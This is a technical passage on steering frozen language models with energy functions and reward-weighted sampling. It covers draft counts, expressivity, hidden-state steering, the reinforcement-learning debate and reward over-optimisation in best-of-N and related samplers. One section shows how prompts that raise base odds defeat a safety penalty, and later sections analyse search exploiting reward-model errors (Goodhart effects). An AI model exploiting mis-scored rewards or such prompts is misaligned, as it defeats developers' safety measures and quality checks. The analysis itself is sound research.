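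Raising the probability of a class of responses from one in a million to one half means moving the odds from 1:999,999 to 1:1, which requires an energy difference of log 999,999, or 13.8 nats. An energy network can easily express that difference, which is only 0.35 nats per token over a 40-token response, but sampling must first produce a response in the class. Plain sampling takes a million drafts on average to produce one, and a program that stops after a million drafts has a 37 per cent chance of having found none.

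The opposite case is suppressing a common behaviour. A 10-nat penalty on a class of responses multiplies its odds by 0.000045. If the base model produces the class half the time, the steered model still produces it about 45 times in a million. But a prompt that raises the base odds raises the steered odds by the same factor.

| Base share of the class | Base odds | Share after a 10-nat penalty |
|---|---|---|
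| 1% | 1:99 | 0.00005% |
| 50% | 1:1 | 0.0045% |
| 99% | 99:1 | 0.45% |
| 99.99% | 9,999:1 | 31% |
| 99.9999% | 999,999:1 | 98% |

A safety test on ordinary prompts might cover only the first two rows. A user who finds a prompt like the one in the last row gets the behaviour nearly every time, even though the penalty works as designed. The developer could train the energy to apply a heavier penalty on such prompts, but would have to anticipate them.

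An infinite penalty would remove the class for every prompt. But suppressing a behaviour that the base model almost always shows is the same task as promoting a rare alternative. In the last row, only one draft in a million would be acceptable, so plain sampling would need about a million drafts per response.

### How many drafts a target needs

Most energies favour many responses by different amounts, so no single class determines the number of drafts. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, give a general answer. It depends on the divergence

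L = KL(P*‖P) = Σ P*(x) log( P*(x) / P(x) )

which is the average, over texts from the target, of the logarithm of the target-to-base ratio. They prove that about exp(L) drafts from the base model are both necessary and sufficient for accurate weighted averages, provided that the log ratio stays close to its average for most texts from the target. The result also covers weights known only up to a constant, as when Z is unknown.

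If a typical text from the target distribution is exp(L) times as probable under the target as under the base model, the base model produces texts of that kind only about once in exp(L) drafts. A program that draws far fewer drafts will usually get none of them, and it can only reweight the drafts it has.

For a hard rule, the ratio is 1/P(permitted) for every text in the target, so the log ratio is constant and exp(L) equals 1/P(permitted). For GPT-2 and the word "amazing", this value is 217, which means it takes an average of 217 drafts to get one permitted text.

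One of their examples shows how the number of drafts grows with length. Suppose a base model writes 100 tokens, each 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the target makes each token a 1 with probability 0.7. The divergence is only 0.082 nats per token, but the total is 8.2 nats, which corresponds to about 3,700 drafts. That figure is a rough guide, because the log ratio varies by about 3.9 nats around its average, a factor of nearly 50. With 1,000 tokens, the same preference requires about 10³⁵ drafts. Whole-response rejection would need even more drafts at each length, because the number depends on the largest target-to-base ratio, which is already 1.4¹⁰⁰, or about 4 × 10¹⁴, for 100 tokens. Exact lookahead values would avoid this growth, if a program could compute them.

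The estimate of exp(L) drafts holds only when the log ratio is usually close to its average, L. It fails for the class whose probability rises from one in a million to one half. Half of the target's texts have a log ratio of 13.1 and the other half have one of −0.7, so none is near the average of 6.2 nats. The estimate is about 500 drafts, but a program needs about a million on average to find one text in the class.

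Chatterjee and Diaconis recommend measuring the largest weight's share of the total weight, averaged over repeated batches, and trusting the estimate if that average is below a threshold such as 0.01. They use a similar example to show where this check can fail. Like the effective sample size, it is misleading when the batch contains no member of the rare class, because the largest of 1,000 equal weights has a share of only 0.001, well below the threshold. Estimating the error from the spread of the sampled weights is more common but worse, because they prove that this method will often indicate success after a number of drafts that doesn't depend on how hard the target is.

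Beh, Flayac and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling*, replace the rule with an exact condition that does not need the log ratio to concentrate. For a sequence of increasingly difficult problems, they prove that the estimate converges if and only if the target-to-base ratio of a text drawn from the target becomes negligible compared with the number of drafts. In the one-in-a-million case, that ratio is 500,000 for half of the target's texts, so the number of drafts must be well above 500,000. When we estimate the probability of a rare event by plain sampling, the condition is that the expected number of instances in the sample grows without limit, so one or two instances are not enough.

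Experiments with real models show the same obstacle. Talwar and colleagues tested samplers for Karan and Du's target, the base probabilities raised to a power α. With 64 particles and α = 4, the effective sample size of the particle method Power-SMC fell from 64 to about 8 within 64 tokens of each resampling. By the end of generation, the particles had only six distinct openings among them. In another method, which estimates lookahead values from sampled continuations, the log weights differed by hundreds of nats, so the single best continuation determined each estimate.

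A simple variant of best-of-N, which repeatedly kept the partial responses with the highest base probability, achieved most of the particle method's accuracy gains, so those gains are weak evidence that the sampler reached its target. When Talwar and colleagues instead trained a model to match the target much more closely, accuracy improved only for some models and tasks.

### Starting from a better proposal

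A developer can reduce the number of drafts by adding instructions to the prompt, which doesn't change any parameters. If a rule requires a certain word, asking for that word makes permitted drafts more common. But the prompt also changes the base probabilities, so the accepted drafts may appear in the wrong proportions.

Kim and colleagues derive a formula for this trade-off when the energy is a hard rule. Let q be the prompted model and q′ the distribution of the drafts that pass the rule. Then

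KL(P*‖q) = KL(P*‖q′) − log(acceptance rate)

The left side is the distance from the target to the proposal. It splits into the error in the final output and the logarithm of the average number of drafts, so both are small when the proposal is close to the target.

In the two-token example, suppose the rule bans responses ending in A. The base model obeys it 30 per cent of the time, and the target gives AB and BB in the ratio 1:5. If a prompt raises AB and BB to 0.4 each and lowers AA and BA to 0.1 each, the acceptance rate rises to 80 per cent, but the output contains AB and BB equally often. The prompted model is 0.466 nats from the target. Of this, 0.243 is error in the output and 0.223 is the logarithm of 1.25, the average number of drafts per accepted response.

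Kim and colleagues report that prompting alone preserved less of the target's diversity than training a separate proposal model. They recommend using prompts to start that training when permitted drafts would otherwise be too rare, and then rejecting any draft that breaks the rule. The output always obeys the rule, but finding permitted text now depends mostly on a model with updated weights.

### What an energy can express

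The base model limits what an energy function can do, but the two together can represent distributions that an ordinary next-token model cannot. Lin and colleagues prove this with texts that consist of a logical formula followed by true-or-false values for its variables that make the formula true. Checking whether given values work is fast, but no known fast method can determine whether a formula has any such values.

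An energy on the whole text only needs to check the answer, giving 0 to correct texts and infinite energy to the rest. A next-token model has to do more, because after writing the formula it must determine which first value can still lead to a correct answer. Lin and colleagues show that, under a standard assumption in complexity theory, no next-token model of reasonable size and speed can do this for formulas of every length. More data or longer training does not help. Such a model can't approximate the probabilities either, and the result holds even for some distributions that give every text a positive probability.

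This does not contradict Blondel and colleagues' finding that every energy on texts of limited length has an equivalent next-token model, because that model may have to grow exponentially with the length of the text. Kim and colleagues prove a version of Lin and colleagues' result that applies directly to a frozen model. They build an efficient base model that writes problems with candidate solutions and a fast yes-or-no filter that checks the solutions. If P ≠ NP, as most computer scientists believe, no efficient next-token model has the same distribution as the filtered base model.

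A distribution can be easy to express with an energy function but hard to sample from. *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (2025) gives the example of texts that state a large number and then its two prime factors. A program can generate them easily by choosing the primes first and multiplying, but a model that writes from left to right has to state the product and then factor it. An energy function could quickly check the multiplication, but a frozen base model that guessed the factors at random would almost never pass the check.

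*Hidden Biases in Conditioning Autoregressive Models* (2026) shows that computing the exact normalising constant is #P-hard even under a much simpler rule that concerns only how a text of fixed length ends. #P-hard means at least as hard as counting all the solutions to such a formula. An exception is a base model in which each token depends only on the one before it, as in the two-token example, which is why that example's target probabilities are easy to calculate.

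The advantage over next-token models is also smaller if those models can write intermediate text before answering. Lin and colleagues show that adding such hidden text removes the limit on which answers a model can represent, but makes the probability of a given answer hard to compute. Their proofs therefore do not show that a frozen model with an energy function can represent more than a model that reasons at length before answering.

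Residual energies improved the base model's perplexity slightly but reliably on three text collections, with both a recurrent network and a transformer. Energies trained without a base model did worse than ordinary language models.

### What stays fixed inside the model

Reweighting happens outside the network, so it doesn't change the base model's stored knowledge or internal computation. If the base model misreads a question, it will misread the question again in the next draft unless the text before that point is different.

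An energy function can supply missing knowledge only by identifying the right answer among the base model's drafts. Suppose a ten-digit telephone number was absent from the base model's training data, so the model picks each digit at random. An energy function that stores the number can raise its probability from one in ten billion to one half by giving it an energy 23 nats lower than that of every other number, but plain sampling would take ten billion drafts on average to produce it. A guide that stored each digit could find the number much sooner. In both cases the knowledge is in the added program, and the base model alone would still pick digits at random.

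The energy does change which openings the frozen network has to continue, and a small change to an opening can have a large effect. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* tested this on 120 AIME problems. Forcing Qwen3-4B-Base to begin with the word "Alright" raised its accuracy from 10.0 to 13.2 per cent without changing any parameters. A copy of the model trained with reinforcement learning usually began with that word.

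A second test took more tokens from the trained copy. Wherever the two models disagreed about the most probable next token, the program used the trained copy's choice, and it sampled from the frozen model everywhere else. The trained copy supplied about 4 per cent of the tokens, but accuracy rose to 18.4 per cent, close to the trained copy's own 19.3 per cent. Responses became almost twice as long as the frozen model's. The frozen model could evidently carry out most of the steps in a better solution once another model had made a few choices for it. The test does not show that an energy function could make those choices without similar training. The program also had to run both models at every step.

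### Shifting the final hidden state

Another way to steer a frozen model is to change the numbers inside it while it runs. The network represents the text so far as a list of d numbers, the final hidden state h, which a fixed output layer W converts into one score per token for the softmax. Entesari, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models*, add a vector u to h at each position and leave W and the rest of the network unchanged. For each prompt, they generate responses, score them and adjust the vectors to increase the reward.

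Adding a vector u to the model's final hidden state generally cannot reproduce the reweighted base model, which is the best solution to the KL-penalised objective from earlier sections. The shift changes the log odds between tokens i and j by (wᵢ − wⱼ) · u, where wᵢ and wⱼ are the tokens' rows in the output layer. It therefore has only d adjustable numbers for the whole vocabulary, where d is the dimension of u, and it cannot change the odds between two tokens with identical rows. An energy on next tokens can change every token's score independently.

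The vectors also depend on the position but not on the tokens written so far. This doesn't matter for the penalty on responses ending in A, because the odds of a final A must fall tenfold whether the first token is A or B. If the penalty instead applies to AA and BB, the odds of a final A must fall tenfold after A and rise tenfold after B. No single shift at the second position can do both, but an energy function on whole responses can express either penalty equally easily.

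A finite shift never gives a token probability 0, so this method cannot enforce a hard rule by itself. Its practical advantage is that each round of responses after the first comes from the shifted model, which may already favour high-scoring text that the base model seldom writes. The first round comes from the base model, and if every response in that round has the same reward, the reward gives no direction for the shift.

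Entesari and colleagues tested four models with about one to fourteen billion parameters on preference and coding tasks. Their method achieved the highest average reward in six of seven combinations of model and task. Its responses were about as diverse and coherent as those from best-of-N. A method that can reach fewer distributions can therefore still be the better choice for finding one high-scoring response.

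### Whether reinforcement learning reaches further

Where low base probabilities are an obstacle, a developer might retrain the model instead. Researchers disagree about how much more a model can do after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which the model writes solutions to problems, a program checks the answers, and training makes the correct solutions more probable.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after reinforcement learning using pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. For a frozen model, this is also the score best-of-k would reach with a perfectly correct energy. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them as k grew into the tens or hundreds. On the Minerva mathematics benchmark, a base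 model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9 per cent more problems than its trained version at k = 128.

Lucky guesses do not seem to explain the result. Yue and colleagues read the base model's reasoning on the hardest school mathematics problems it solved in the GSM8K dataset, and found at least one valid solution for 24 of the 25 problems. They conclude that the training makes existing solutions easier to find but adds no new ones, and can even lose some. Training on a stronger model's solutions did extend the range of problems a model could solve.

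*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) summarises two main lines of reply. Some researchers find gains when they judge the reasoning as well as the final answer, and others find that longer and more carefully controlled training does extend a model's reach.

Cai and colleagues' own results support Yue and colleagues on standard training, which lowered the average pass@256 of five models by 0.5 percentage points. Cai and colleagues also explain why the model learns nothing from the hardest problems. A common training algorithm compares each solution's reward with the average for a group of solutions to the same problem. If all of them fail, every reward equals the average, so the problem has no effect on the reward-driven update.

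To get past this, they gave the models worked solutions to 20 problems per round, near the limit of what each model could solve, and then resumed reinforcement learning. After three rounds, average pass@256 was 9.8 points higher than for the base models. The worked solutions came from a teacher, so the gain does not show that the reward alone could have produced it.

The most recent results are mixed. *Flat-RLVR* (2026) reports that a model trained with a standard method could no longer solve 6.3 per cent of the problems the base model could solve and newly solved 5.4 per cent, while a model trained with a modified method stayed ahead of the base model at every number of attempts. Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, found that training raised accuracy from 58.0 to 61.3 per cent with one attempt and from 94.5 to 96.9 per cent with 256. They take this as proof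 that the base model already had the knowledge. The base model's 94.5 per cent supports them for most problems, but the rise at 256 attempts is the opposite of the decline Yue and colleagues observed. Their stronger evidence is that simple classifiers applied to the model's internal states detected planted reasoning errors about equally well throughout training.

"Sharpening" can refer to two explanations of the gains from training, and *What RL Brings to Reasoning* helps to separate them. The first is that training makes the base model's most probable responses still more probable. Doing this directly did not reproduce the gains. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, it raised the accuracy of three models by 2.4 to 3.5 points, but the trained versions were still about 10 to 11 points ahead. The second is that training favours correct responses, including improbable ones, and this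 experiment does not rule out that training mainly does that. The program that took 4 per cent of its tokens from the trained model solved 67.5 per cent of the AIME problems within 256 attempts, compared with 61.4 per cent for the trained model alone. Some of the base model's variety was evidently useful, and training had reduced it.

None of these experiments can show that a base model assigns a solution zero probability. If a model fails 256 times in a row, its chance of success per attempt is probably below about 1.2 per cent, but it could be one in a hundred or one in a trillion. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that with an astronomically large k even random tokens would eventially form a correct solution. Suppose that training raises a solution's probability from one in 10,000 to 30 per cent. An energy difference of 8.4 nats would produce the same increase in a frozen model, so training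 has not made possible anything that was impossible before. In practice, though, a problem that the base model would have failed to solve in most batches of 256 attempts now takes only a few attempts.

A frozen model starts from the same base probabilities for every prompt, so a program has to repeat the search for rare responses each time. Training changes the model that proposes the next batch, so each round can build on the last. If ten rounds each multiplied the odds of a class of rare responses by four, its probability would rise from one in a million to about one half, without a large jump in any round.

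That route requires a reward that scores better failed attempts above worse ones. If only complete success is rewarded, training must find the first one-in-a-million response by the same search as a frozen model. However, the model uses the same parameters for every prompt, so training on problems it sometimes solves can also raise its chances on problems it has never solved. A frozen base model cannot improve in this way, although a developer can keep training the energy and the guide that steer it.

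## When the energy is wrong: errors that grow with search

A learned energy always has some errors, and a search for low-energy responses also finds responses whose energy is mistakenly low. This leads to over-optimisation, where responses score better on the learned energy while their true quality falls. It differs from the errors in lookahead values that accumulate over a long response, because it occurs even if the sampler uses the learned energy perfectly. Most research on over-optimisation uses rewards, which are negative energies, so from here on a higher score is better.

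### A rare mistake with a high score

Suppose a base model answers a maths question correctly 20 per cent of the time. A reward model gives correct answers a score of 1 and nearly all wrong answers 0. But one answer in a thousand is a wrong answer in an unusual format, and the reward model gives it 2. The table shows what happens when a program returns the highest-scoring of N drafts.

| Drafts | Correct answer returned | Mis-scored answer returned | Average score |
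|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.0% | 0.1% | 0.20 |
| 4 | 58.8% | 0.4% | 0.60 |
| 24 | 97.2% | 2.4% | 1.02 |
| 100 | 90.5% | 9.5% | 1.10 |
| 1,000 | 36.8% | 63.2% | 1.63 |
| 10,000 | under 0.01% | over 99.99% | 2.00 |

Accuracy peaks at 24 drafts. Beyond about 1,600 drafts, best-of-N does worse than a single random draft, although the average score is still rising.

The reward model is right about 999 answers in a thousand, but best-of-N depends mostly on the top of the ranking. With 64 drafts, the returned response nearly half the time comes from the top 1 per cent of scores. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, prove that more drafts can lower true quality only if, somewhere in the ranking, higher-scoring responses are worse on average than lower-scoring ones. They also show that a flaw confined to the top share δ of scores has little effect until N approaches 1/δ. In this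 example, 1/δ is 1,000.

When a program samples from the target distribution instead, the danger comes from a small β rather than a large N. With weights of exp(r/β), mis-scored answers make up 0.5 per cent of the target at β = 1, 42 per cent at β = 0.2 and 99 per cent at β = 0.1. The best choice, β = 0.3, gives 78 per cent correct answers. A larger β leaves too many ordinary wrong answers, and a smaller one gives the mis-scored answers too much weight.

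### A limit on every algorithm

How much harm can an imperfect reward do? Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, answer in terms of two quantities. The reward error is the average squared difference between the learned reward r̂ and the true reward r over the base model's responses to a prompt:

ε² = Σ P(x) (r̂(x) − r(x))²

The coverage coefficient compares the base model with some better distribution q, such as one that returns only correct answers:

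C = Σ q(x) · q(x)/P(x)

C is the average, over responses sampled from q, of each response's probability under q divided by its probability under the base model. A larger C means poorer coverage. If q is the base model conditioned on a class of responses with base probability p, then C is 1/p, which is 5 for the correct answers in the example. If q is any reweighting of the base model, a large batch of n drafts has an effective sample size of about n/C.

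Their Proposition 2.3 holds for any algorithm, any base model and any value of C from 16 up to the largest that the base model allows. It states that there is always some true reward, some learned reward with error of at most ε², and some q with a coverage coefficient of at most C, for which

(average true reward under q) − (average true reward of the algorithm's output) ≥ ¼ √(C ε²)

With ε = 0.1 and C = 100, the shortfall is at least 0.25.

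More computation cannot remove this limit, because the algorithm can draw responses and read their base probabilities and learned scores, but it never receives the true reward. For example, suppose the learned reward gives every response the same score, and two separate classes of response, A and B, each have base probability 1/C. The true reward exceeds the learned score by Δ either on all of A or on all of B, and equals it everywhere else. The squared error is Δ²/C in both cases, so it equals ε² when Δ is √(C ε²). Since the algorithm receives the same inputs in both cases, it must produce the same output distribution. It cannot give more than half its probability to each class, so in at least one case its expected true reward is at least Δ/2 lower than if it always chose from the better class. The general bound holds for any base model, but its constant is a quarter instead of a half.

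The proposition describes a worst case, and the shortfall on a particular task may be much smaller. To lower the limit, a developer needs a more accurate reward or a base model that writes good responses more often.

### Why best-of-N improves and then degrades

For best-of-N, Huang and colleagues prove that once N is somewhat larger than C, the shortfall is at most a constant times

R · C · log(R/ε) / N + √(N ε²)

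where R is the largest possible reward. The first term shrinks as N grows, because a larger batch is more likely to contain a response as good as those from q. The second term grows because best-of-N can make any response up to N times as probable as it was under the base model. The average squared error of the returned responses can therefore be up to N times ε², and their average error up to √(N ε²).

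The N that best balances the two terms grows as (C/ε)^(2/3), and the shortfall is then proportional to ε^(2/3), apart from a logarithmic factor. The lower limit on the shortfall for any algorithm is proportional to ε. If ε is 0.001, ε^(2/3) is 0.01. Huang and colleagues also show that for every N there are problems on which best-of-N does no better than the ε^(2/3) scaling.

Best-of-N does much better when no response is many times more probable under q than under the base model. With a well-chosen N, it then comes within a logarithmic factor of the general limit. This often applies to questions with right and wrong answers, where the largest ratio between q and the base model equals the average ratio. But the developer still has to find a good N, which can differ between prompts.

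### Pessimistic rejection sampling

Huang and colleagues' own method, InferenceTimePessimism, replaces the KL penalty with one based on the χ² divergence, which equals (C − 1)/2 and so rises steeply when a response becomes much more probable than it was under the base model. The best distribution under this penalty gives each response the weight

max(0, (r̂(x) − λ)/β)

The threshold λ makes the weights average 1 over the base model's responses, so Z is 1. The corresponding energy is infinite for scores at or below λ. The program

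1. draws N responses and finds the λ that makes their average weight 1,
2. checks drafts one at a time and keeps each with a probability equal to its weight divided by the largest possible weight, (R − λ)/β, and
3. returns the first draft it keeps, or one extra draft if it keeps none.

This weight rises linearly with the score, while exp(r/β) rises exponentially. In the maths example, a β of about 0.2 puts λ near 0, so a mis-scored answer has only twice the weight of a correct one. The target then contains 99 per cent correct answers, compared with 78 per cent for the best exponential weighting. Rejection sampling takes about ten drafts per answer with linear weights and about 109 with exponential weights. In general, the number of drafts grows in proportion to R/β for linear weights but can grow as exp(R/β) for exponential weights.

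More drafts only bring the program closer to a target that β has already fixed. If β is proportional to ε/√C, the shortfall is within a constant factor of the lower bound for any algorithm. But developers rarely know ε or C, so they have to tune β on prompts with known answers. The guarantee also only sets a minimum accuracy, so accuracy that starts above it can still fall towards it as N grows.

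Huang and colleagues tested the method on school mathematics problems (GSM8K), college mathematics and chemistry questions (from MMLU) and harder mathematics problems (MATH). They generated about 20,000 answers per question and gave both methods a budget of 8,192 drafts. The table shows the change in accuracy on GSM8K as a percentage of the base model's accuracy.

| Base model | Reward model | Best-of-N | Pessimistic sampler |
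|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-Mini | OASST, 1.4 billion parameters | −5.6% | +0.9% |
| Phi-3-Mini | Gemma-RM, 2 billion | +4.1% | +5.6% |
| Phi-3-Mini | Llama-RM, 3 billion | +12.1% | +12.0% |
| Phi-3-Mini | ARMO-RM, 8 billion | +13.1% | +12.4% |
| Mistral-7B | OASST | −12.1% | +4.2% |
| Mistral-7B | Gemma-RM | +22.5% | +25.4% |
| Mistral-7B | Llama-RM | +58.3% | +57.3% |
| Mistral-7B | ARMO-RM | +63.7% | +53.2% |

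With the weakest reward model, best-of-N was worse than a single draft, and the pessimistic sampler prevented the loss. With the two strongest reward models, best-of-N did as well or better, by more than ten points in one case. Many of the differences on MMLU and MATH were within the margin of error. But on MATH with Mistral-7B and OASST, best-of-N lost 20.1 per cent while the pessimistic sampler gained 10.3 per cent.

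The comparison favours the pessimistic sampler because the researchers picked its best β for each combination but left N at 8,192 for best-of-N. When they also tuned N, the two methods performed similarly, which fits their theory for right-or-wrong answers. They expect the pessimistic sampler to have a larger advantage when the true reward also depends on the quality of the reasoning, but they did not test this.

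### When a KL penalty fails

A KL penalty does not always limit the damage from reward errors. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, show that it can fail when the reward error is heavy-tailed. An error X is heavy-tailed if

exp(tx) · Pr(X > x) grows without limit as x increases, for every t > 0

Very large errors then become rarer more slowly than under any exponential decay.

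Suppose the probability of an error above x is 1/x³. A new distribution raises the probability of errors above a threshold t to 10/t and leaves the relative probabilities of all other responses unchanged. This adds at least 10 to the average score for each value of t listed below.

| Threshold | Base probability | New probability | KL from the base, in nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10⁻⁶ | 0.1 | 1.06 |
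| 1,000 | 10⁻⁹ | 0.01 | 0.15 |
| 1,000,000 | 10⁻¹⁸ | 0.00001 | 0.0003 |

A distribution can therefore achieve any average score with a KL divergence arbitrarily close to zero. Nearly all its responses are ones the base model would have written, so true quality stays at the base model's level. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

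If a reward has a heavy tail, the average of exp(r/β) is infinite for every β, so no target distribution exists. Real reward models read texts of limited length, so their scores have a maximum. Kwa and colleagues still count a reward as heavy-tailed in practice if its distribution follows a heavy tail up to very large values. Capping the score prevents the failure but removes real differences between very good outcomes.

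A program that samples from a frozen model has some protection, since it would almost never draw a response with a probability of 10⁻¹⁸. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) covers rewards whose tails shrink at least as fast as exp(−x^θ), up to a scale factor. For these rewards, the average learned score under best-of-N grows no faster than (log N)^(1/θ). With θ = ½, going from 1,000 drafts to a million raises this bound about fourfold. The bound does not apply to tails as heavy as 1/x³. Even where it applies, true quality can still fall while the learned score stays within the bound.

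Light tails are not enough to make search safe either. Kwa and colleagues prove that lowering β raises true quality without limit if quality has no upper bound, error and quality are both light-tailed, and the two are independent of each other. Without independence, the conclusion can fail. Suppose true quality follows a bell curve centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 1. The score has a bell-shaped error with a standard deviation of 2 for responses with quality between −1 and 1, and no error for the rest. Extreme scores then come almost entirely from mediocre responses, and the average quality of responses above a rising threshold approaches 1. (Kwa and colleagues give the limit as 0, but the highest scores favour the upper end of the range.)

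### Evidence from real reward models

Kwa and colleagues scored 16,000 texts written by Llama 7B-chat with the Starling 7B reward model. The scores roughly followed a bell curve, which points to light tails. Results for random tokens were consistent with light tails for a smaller reward model and ambiguous for Starling. They also searched for token sequences with high scores. Using the best one in 1 per cent of outputs would have required 13.35 nats of KL divergence and raised the average score by less than 0.03, the opposite of the heavy-tailed pattern. The search covered only a small part of the possible texts, so it cannot rule out rarer and larger errors.

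Yet over-optimisation occurs in practice, and Kwa and colleagues suspect that the cause is dependence between error and quality. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, work out one such case. Suppose the scores of correct answers follow a bell curve with mean m₁ and standard deviation s₁, and those of wrong answers one with a lower mean m₂ but a larger standard deviation s₂. The highest of N scores from a bell curve is roughly its mean plus √(2 log N) standard deviations. The best wrong answer therefore catches up with the best correct one at about

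N = exp( (m₁ − m₂)² / (2(s₂ − s₁)²) )

If the means are 1 apart, this is about 7 drafts when the standard deviations differ by 0.5 and about 270,000 when they differ by 0.2. Yano and colleagues scored 10,000 answers for each of 2,878 pairings of a problem with a language model. Correct answers had higher average scores, but wrong answers' scores often varied more, so the conditions for an eventual decline were common.

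Gui and colleagues tested 65 combinations of task and reward model for this decline, with 32 responses per prompt. In six combinations, all in code generation, the top eighth of responses by score were worse than average. With one reward model, accuracy peaked at 2 responses and fell 5.9 percentage points by 32. With three others, accuracy was highest with a single response and fell by 7.6 to 17.1 points. The other four tasks had no such failures, but 32 responses per prompt are too few to reveal a flaw that affects one response in a thousand.

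Changing how a reward model receives its input can also make accuracy fall as the number of drafts grows. On 500 competition mathematics problems, accuracy showed no clear decline up to 256 drafts when a reward model based on Tulu 3 received both the question and the answer. When it received only the answer, accuracy peaked at 4 drafts and then fell by 6 points. Replacing the question with a placeholder caused no clear decline, so the altered chat format, rather than the missing question, may have caused the drop.

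### Best-of-Tails

Linear weights limit the harm from mis-scored responses, but they also make less use of a reward that is right. Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026), in *Best-of-Tails*, choose between the two kinds of weight separately for each prompt. Their weight for a score r between 0 and 1 is

(1 + (α − 1) r/τ)^(1/(α − 1))

where τ sets the overall strength. As α approaches 1 this becomes the exponential weight exp(r/τ), and at α = 2 it is linear.

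The program sets α from the spacing of the highest scores. It takes the top K = √N of N scores and measures each one's distance from the maximum of 1. It then divides the (K+1)th score's distance by each of these distances and averages the logarithms of the ratios. This average, κ, is called the Hill estimate. The program then sets α = 1 + κ/(κ + κ₀), where κ₀ is a constant that the researchers usually set to the median κ across prompts.

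Suppose the third-highest score is 0.90 and κ₀ is 0.5. If the top two scores are 0.99 and 0.95, κ is 1.50 and α is 1.75. If they are 0.92 and 0.91, κ is 0.16 and α is 1.25. With τ = 0.1, a response that scores 1 gets 2.2 times the weight of one that scores 0.5 in the first case and 5.9 times in the second. With exponential weights, it would get 148 times the weight in both cases.

Hsu and colleagues call a large κ a heavy tail, meaning that many responses score close to the maximum, whereas Kwa and colleagues use the term for unbounded errors. Hsu and colleagues' argument for caution when κ is large rests on approximate upper bounds on the shortfall. The formula differs slightly from the pessimistic sampler at α = 2. It uses a fixed 1 where Huang and colleagues solve for a threshold, so it always gives low-scoring responses some weight.

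The tests used GSM8K, MMLU and MATH with three base models, four reward models and up to 1,024 drafts. Another test, on general instructions, measured true quality with a separate reward model. Hsu and colleagues report that best-of-N often declined at large N and that the linear weights stopped improving early. Their method, they report, reached higher true rewards than the linear weights and did not decline. They acknowledge that the Hill estimate is noisy with fewer than 50 drafts, that scores in several clusters can distort it, and that the formula for α is a heuristic.

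The method has a deeper limit because κ depends only on the learned scores. If two prompts have identical scores, the method would treat them alike, even if the top responses were excellent for one and wrong for the other. Gui and colleagues did not test Best-of-Tails, but they found that a different score-only measure, the spread of the top scores, was no better than chance at predicting where limiting N would help.

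### SLOP

With some known answers, a developer can instead measure how far to trust each score. Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino (2026), in *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP*, use the target

P*(x) = P(x)^a · exp(b · r(x)) / Z

The power a sharpens the base model's distribution when a is above 1 and flattens it when a is below 1, and b sets the influence of the reward. With several models, each has its own power, and the result is a product of experts called a sharpened logarithmic opinion pool, or SLOP.

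The program sets the powers by drawing candidate answers to questions with known solutions, then using gradient ascent to raise the average true reward of the selected answers. On new questions, it draws candidates from one frozen model and resamples them, correcting for having drawn them from that model.

In one experiment, the frozen model LLaVA-1.5-7B answered 63.4 per cent of multiple-choice science questions with images correctly. The researchers paired it with an artificial reward whose accuracy they could set, fitted a and b on 200 questions, and tested on 4,041 others. When the reward was accurate, the fit relied on it almost entirely. When the reward was right less than about 40 per cent of the time, roughly the rate for guessing, b became negative because an answer the reward favoured was more likely to be wrong. A negative b helps only while the reward stays wrong in the same way.

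A second experiment combined four small language models on GSM8K, with 200 questions for fitting and 1,119 for testing. Each model scored the answers by their average log-probability per token, without a separate reward model.

| Model that wrote the answers | Single draft | Best version of best-of-N | SLOP, sampled | SLOP, highest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | 43.7% | 59.4% | 60.1% | 62.8% |
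| Qwen2-1.5B | 44.1% | 63.2% | 64.2% | 66.0% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 63.6% | 75.5% | 76.1% | 76.9% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 81.5% | 84.5% | 83.9% | 84.3% |

The gains over best-of-N were modest, and there was no gain when the strongest model wrote the answers. Adding models also helps less if they make the same mistakes. In Wang and colleagues' analysis of equally reliable models whose scores have a correlation of 0.5, four models provide as much information as 1.6 independent ones, and adding more can never raise that number above two.

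The fitted powers apply to every prompt, so they cannot correct an error that appears only on kinds of questions missing from the fitting set. Wang and colleagues tested only question answering and mathematics, with small models.

### Signs of a wrong energy

The clearest sign of this problem is that the learned score rises while an independent measure of quality falls. To detect it, a developer has to measure quality at several values of N or β, using prompts with known answers or human judgments. A second reward model trained on the same preferences is a poor check, because it may give high scores to the same bad responses.

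Gui and colleagues test for this by comparing the true quality of each prompt's top-scoring responses with the average for all its responses. If the top group is worse, they lower N, choosing the new value on half the prompts and checking it on the other half. In the six combinations where the top group was worse, lowering N raised accuracy by 9.2 points over always using 32 drafts. They could predict where a lower N would help almost as well from an ordinary measure, how often the reward ranks a correct answer above a wrong one. The test only works if the top group is small enough, however. In the maths example, 99 per cent of the top eighth of answers are correct, yet best-of-N usually fails with 1,000 drafts.

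Yano and colleagues try to find the turning point without labels. They fit two bell curves to the scores, assume the curve with the higher mean contains the correct answers, and stop drawing drafts once N passes the predicted turning point, but never before 32. This improved accuracy on problems where extra drafts hurt, but not on problems where they helped. The method can stop at the wrong point if wrong answers have the higher average score or the scores do not form two groups.

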